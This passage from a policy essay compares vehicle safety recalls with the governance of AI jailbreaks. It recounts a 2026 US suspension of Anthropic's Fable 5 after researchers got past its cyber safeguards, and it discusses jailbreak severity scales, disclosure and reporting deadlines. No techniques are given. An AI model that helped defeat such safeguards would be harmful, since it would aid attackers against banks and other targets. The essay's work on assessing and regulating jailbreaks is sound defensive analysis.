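Under American law, NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Investigators often establish a defect by counting failures on the road. For the Jeep, that count would have been zero, since nobody had confirmed an attack outside research.

In draft guidance the following April, NHTSA (2016) explained why this does not matter. Investigators need a record of failures when they do not know the cause of a problem. If they know the cause, as they did with the open port, a defect can exist before anything has gone wrong. They then have to judge whether it poses an unreasonable risk in the future. NHTSA relied on a 1977 court ruling about carburettors that could start engine fires. The judges considered even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries unreasonable, because the purpose of the law is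 to prevent injuries before they happen.

In its draft, NHTSA judged the probability of an attack partly by the expertise, knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity an attacker would need. These closely match four of the five attack-potential factors in the vehicle security standard. The standard's fifth factor is the time an attack takes, whereas NHTSA used the time since somebody discovered the vulnerability, presumably because attackers have more chances to use a flaw that has been known for months.

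This reasoning came after the recall, and because the company cooperated, NHTSA never had to defend it in court for the Jeep. The final guidance was also narrower. In September, NHTSA (2016) postponed its answers on cyber security to later guidance but insisted that the subject was within its authority. It kept the principle that a vulnerability in automated safety technology is a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk.

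The same principle could apply to stickers that make a vehicle misread a stop sign. Once engineers can reliably reproduce the error and know its cause, a regulator would not have to wait for a crash before acting. The manufacturer might object that the sign is at fault, since NHTSA's draft excluded failures caused by road conditions. That objection is weak if a careful human driver would read the same sign correctly.

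### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had approved the release (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

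Within three days, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the calls who said the company had brushed off the concerns. But a source close to Anthropic said officials had given no details and only asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes.

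At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Since the company could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Officials gave several reasons for the order:

- One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim of a jailbreak had alarmed the administration, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks.
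- Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.
- Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government, which had damaged trust.
- Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he placed responsibility for such assessments elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

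These reasons point to different remedies. A faulty safeguard needs repair, a risk from foreign armies calls for limits on who may use the model, and a company that ignores warnings might deserve a fine. The letter contained no details of the security concern, so Anthropic could not tell which problem it had to solve to get the order lifted.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with such a weakness, nobody could release a frontier model. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to establish a transparent process based on technical facts.

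Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily during the suspension and trained the new classifier described earlier. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after what he called an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

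### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's best evidence was the comparison with weaker models described earlier. The company ran it itself, so outside opinions matter.

Anthropic gave a copy of the research to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She read it and concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter he organised against the restrictions (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Their expertise is relevant, but many of them use such models at work and had an interest in getting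 this one back.

Administration officials described a much more serious failure, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. No published evidence appears to support this. The Commerce Department had treated the old safeguards as inadequate, but according to Anthropic, the department's own testing centre later examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

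On the public evidence, the jailbreak was probably minor. Officials had less evidence when they acted, and a credible report of a way round the safeguards of such a capable model deserved urgent investigation. But comparing the model with weaker ones does not take weeks. On 26 June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested. CNAS proposed a standing process in which government testers would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity before officials chose a response.

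The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, but Fable 5 users send requests and receive answers without getting the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce also cited a provision on military intelligence users from certain countries, yet applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. At least one company sued on 23 June.

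A car manufacturer facing a recall order is in a stronger position than Anthropic, which received a private letter. The manufacturer knows it will be judged on whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It can present evidence before NHTSA makes a final decision, and it can contest an order in court. Several of the rulings NHTSA cites come from such disputes with General Motors and Ford. Kessler told Congress that letters like the one sent to Anthropic do not need the interagency review that licence applications get. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

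### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute lasted partly because the two sides had no common way to describe the jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

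Assessors score a jailbreak on the four factors listed earlier (capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability) and add up the points. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell good answers from bad ones. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

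The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software. Not allowing them to lower it is a sensible safeguard when the developer does the scoring, because developers will usually prefer a lower level.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets the hypothetical model to help expert hackers attack several kinds of banking software. She reports it privately, and two weeks later somebody else posts the same technique online. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 4 on each axis and invented bands for the totals: 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 16 critical.

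| Axis | Private report | After the technique appears online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |
| Level | Medium (CJS-2) | High (CJS-3) |

If the developer expects a fix to take months, assessors could raise the second result to critical. They could not reduce it to medium on the grounds that few criminals read the website where it appeared. A new assessment could still lower the level later, for instance if a freely available model gained the same abilities.

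How easily a weakness can be discovered makes more sense as a factor when deciding how to respond after approval than when setting the pass mark of an approval test, because a developer has to react faster to a technique that anyone can copy.

The vehicle method keeps the difficulty of an attack separate from its impact until the last step, whereas the CJS scale adds the two together. It also separates finding a technique from using it, as Breier and Hou recommended for attacks on car hardware. The scale has no direct equivalent of the vehicle factors for equipment and window of opportunity, but these hardly matter for a public chat page. The vehicle factors don't include breadth, although it would be useful for rating a sticker design that fools every car with the same classifier.

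Adding the scores can underrate a dangerous jailbreak. With the invented bands, a jailbreak that gives experts exceptional help against almost any target would score 4 + 4. If it took a skilled team months to find and was hard to use, the other two axes would add nothing, and it would be rated medium. A foreign intelligence service might have such a team. Assessors can raise the level, but a regulator should not leave that to the developer's discretion. The regulator could require at least a high rating whenever the capability gain is at its maximum.

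### Criticism and rival scales

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised scale since July, and no regulator appears to have adopted it. The critics mostly accept the need for a common scale and argue about who should control it.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a response to the outline Anthropic published on 30 June, compares a jailbreak score with CVSS, which has rated software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 for about two decades. Many organisations used CVSS ratings to decide what to repair first, although a basic score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is connected to anything important. A jailbreak score could mislead people in the same way. The same technique is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a bank's servers than in a customer service chatbot, and Anthropic's four axes don't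 include this difference.

The author also objects to companies maintaining the scale that rates their own products. He would prefer the scale to come from an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security that is developing its own scoring system. He is a founding member of that scoring project, so he has a stake in the choice, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

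Researchers who report jailbreaks see the same conflict from the other side. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but want independent experts to hear appeals against a developer's rating. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons required confidentiality agreements covering everything a participant found. But Anthropic's new channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

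CNAS proposed four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth resemble Anthropic's. Depth measures whether a jailbreak lasts for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agentic task. This would be a useful addition, since a criminal breaking into a bank needs help with many steps. Without it, a jailbreak that works for one answer might get the same score as one that lasts all day.

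### Repairing a car, a hosted model and published weights

| | Family car | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest protection | Block remote access, or switch off one function | Block one kind of request, or close the service | Stop distributing new copies |
| Time to reach every user | Months or years if owners must act | Hours | Never |
| What remains exposed | Cars whose owners have not responded | Nothing, if the protection works | Every copy already downloaded |
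| Main cost of acting by mistake | Needless updates or workshop visits | Everyone loses the service at once | Honest newcomers lose access, while attackers keep their copies |

The network operator could quickly block remote access to all the Jeeps at once, but changing their software took much longer because it meant reaching individual owners. Over-the-air updates avoid many workshop visits, but retraining a sign classifier still takes time, and the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of any change that affects the car's cyber security performance.

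Another quick remedy is to remove the sticker from the sign, which protects every car at the junction, including those of other manufacturers. Someone could still put the same design on another sign, so the manufacturer has to repair the classifier too. Until then, the manufacturer could switch off the function that slows for stop signs and clearly tell drivers that it has done so.

Because a hosted model is easy to withdraw, an authority may do so too readily. Withdrawal would cut off criminals, but it would also cut off a bank's security staff, perhaps halfway through a repair. Narrower measures are usually available. The developer could send every cyber security request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 already did with blocked requests, and leave the rest of the service running. If that were not enough, it could restrict the dangerous abilities to verified customers. The authority should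 close the service only if the developer cannot contain the problem any other way.

None of this works for published weights, because the developer cannot recall them. The authority can only protect the likely targets, for example by warning banks and helping them repair the software that the model is good at attacking. It can control the risk from the model itself only before the weights are published, so requirements for open weights should focus mainly on the decision to publish.

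### Which reports the law already requires

Developers already have to report some incidents. The EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving the most advanced models, and the code of practice sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect in January 2027.

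The reporting duties in Europe and California mostly begin when something has gone badly wrong. They usually don't cover a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it, so neither would probably have required a report of Amazon's discovery. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, but the promise is voluntary and the company decides which ones are significant.

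NHTSA's reasoning about defects supports earlier reporting. If testers can reproduce a weakness and know that it defeats a safeguard, the authority should hear about it even if nobody has been harmed.

### Triggers, deadlines and appeals

The simplest trigger for a response is evidence that the product no longer meets the claim behind its approval, such as a jailbreak or a sticker that would have made it fail the approval test. Confirmed misuse should be a separate trigger, since attackers may do serious damage with a method that would not have made the product fail that test.

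A regulator also has to replace "a reasonable timeframe" with actual deadlines. The following periods are suggestions, counted from the moment the developer reproduces the jailbreak:

| Severity | Report to the authority | Temporary protection | Repair that outside testers have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 hours | 24 hours | 30 days |
| High | 3 days | 7 days | 60 days |
| Medium or low | Next quarterly report | At the developer's discretion | Next major version |

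The developer should have no more than two days to try to reproduce a credible report, because without a deadline it could delay the whole process by not looking. After the repair, testers should try variations of the jailbreak, since a classifier that blocks the reported technique in 99% of cases may do much worse against a slightly different one.

Car manufacturers need more time to repair a weakness, but not to report it. American law already requires them to notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. In the Jeep case, the company never accepted that it had a defect, so a deadline that depended on its decision would not have started. The deadline should run from when engineers confirm the weakness, whether or not the company calls it a defect.

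Strict duties could discourage companies from looking for weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a related problem, in which developers worried about lawsuits have a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. Security experts also told Axios that developers who fear punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on. A regulator can reduce these incentives by penalising late reports and missed repairs, but not the discovery of a weakness.

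An authority needs the power to suspend a service in an emergency, and the developer needs protection against misuse of that power. One solution is a suspension that expires after 72 hours unless the authority has reproduced the jailbreak, compared it with what other available models can do, and given the developer written reasons. The developer could then appeal to an independent technical panel, which would have a week to decide. The order should also state the conditions for lifting it. In June, such a rule would have required the Commerce Department to explain by Monday evening whether Anthropic had to repair a classifier, verify its users' nationality or do something else.

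Researchers need a right of appeal too. If the developer rates a jailbreak as low severity and the person who found it disagrees, an outside expert should be able to repeat the assessment confidentially. Otherwise, the developer would control both the rating and the deadline that depends on it.
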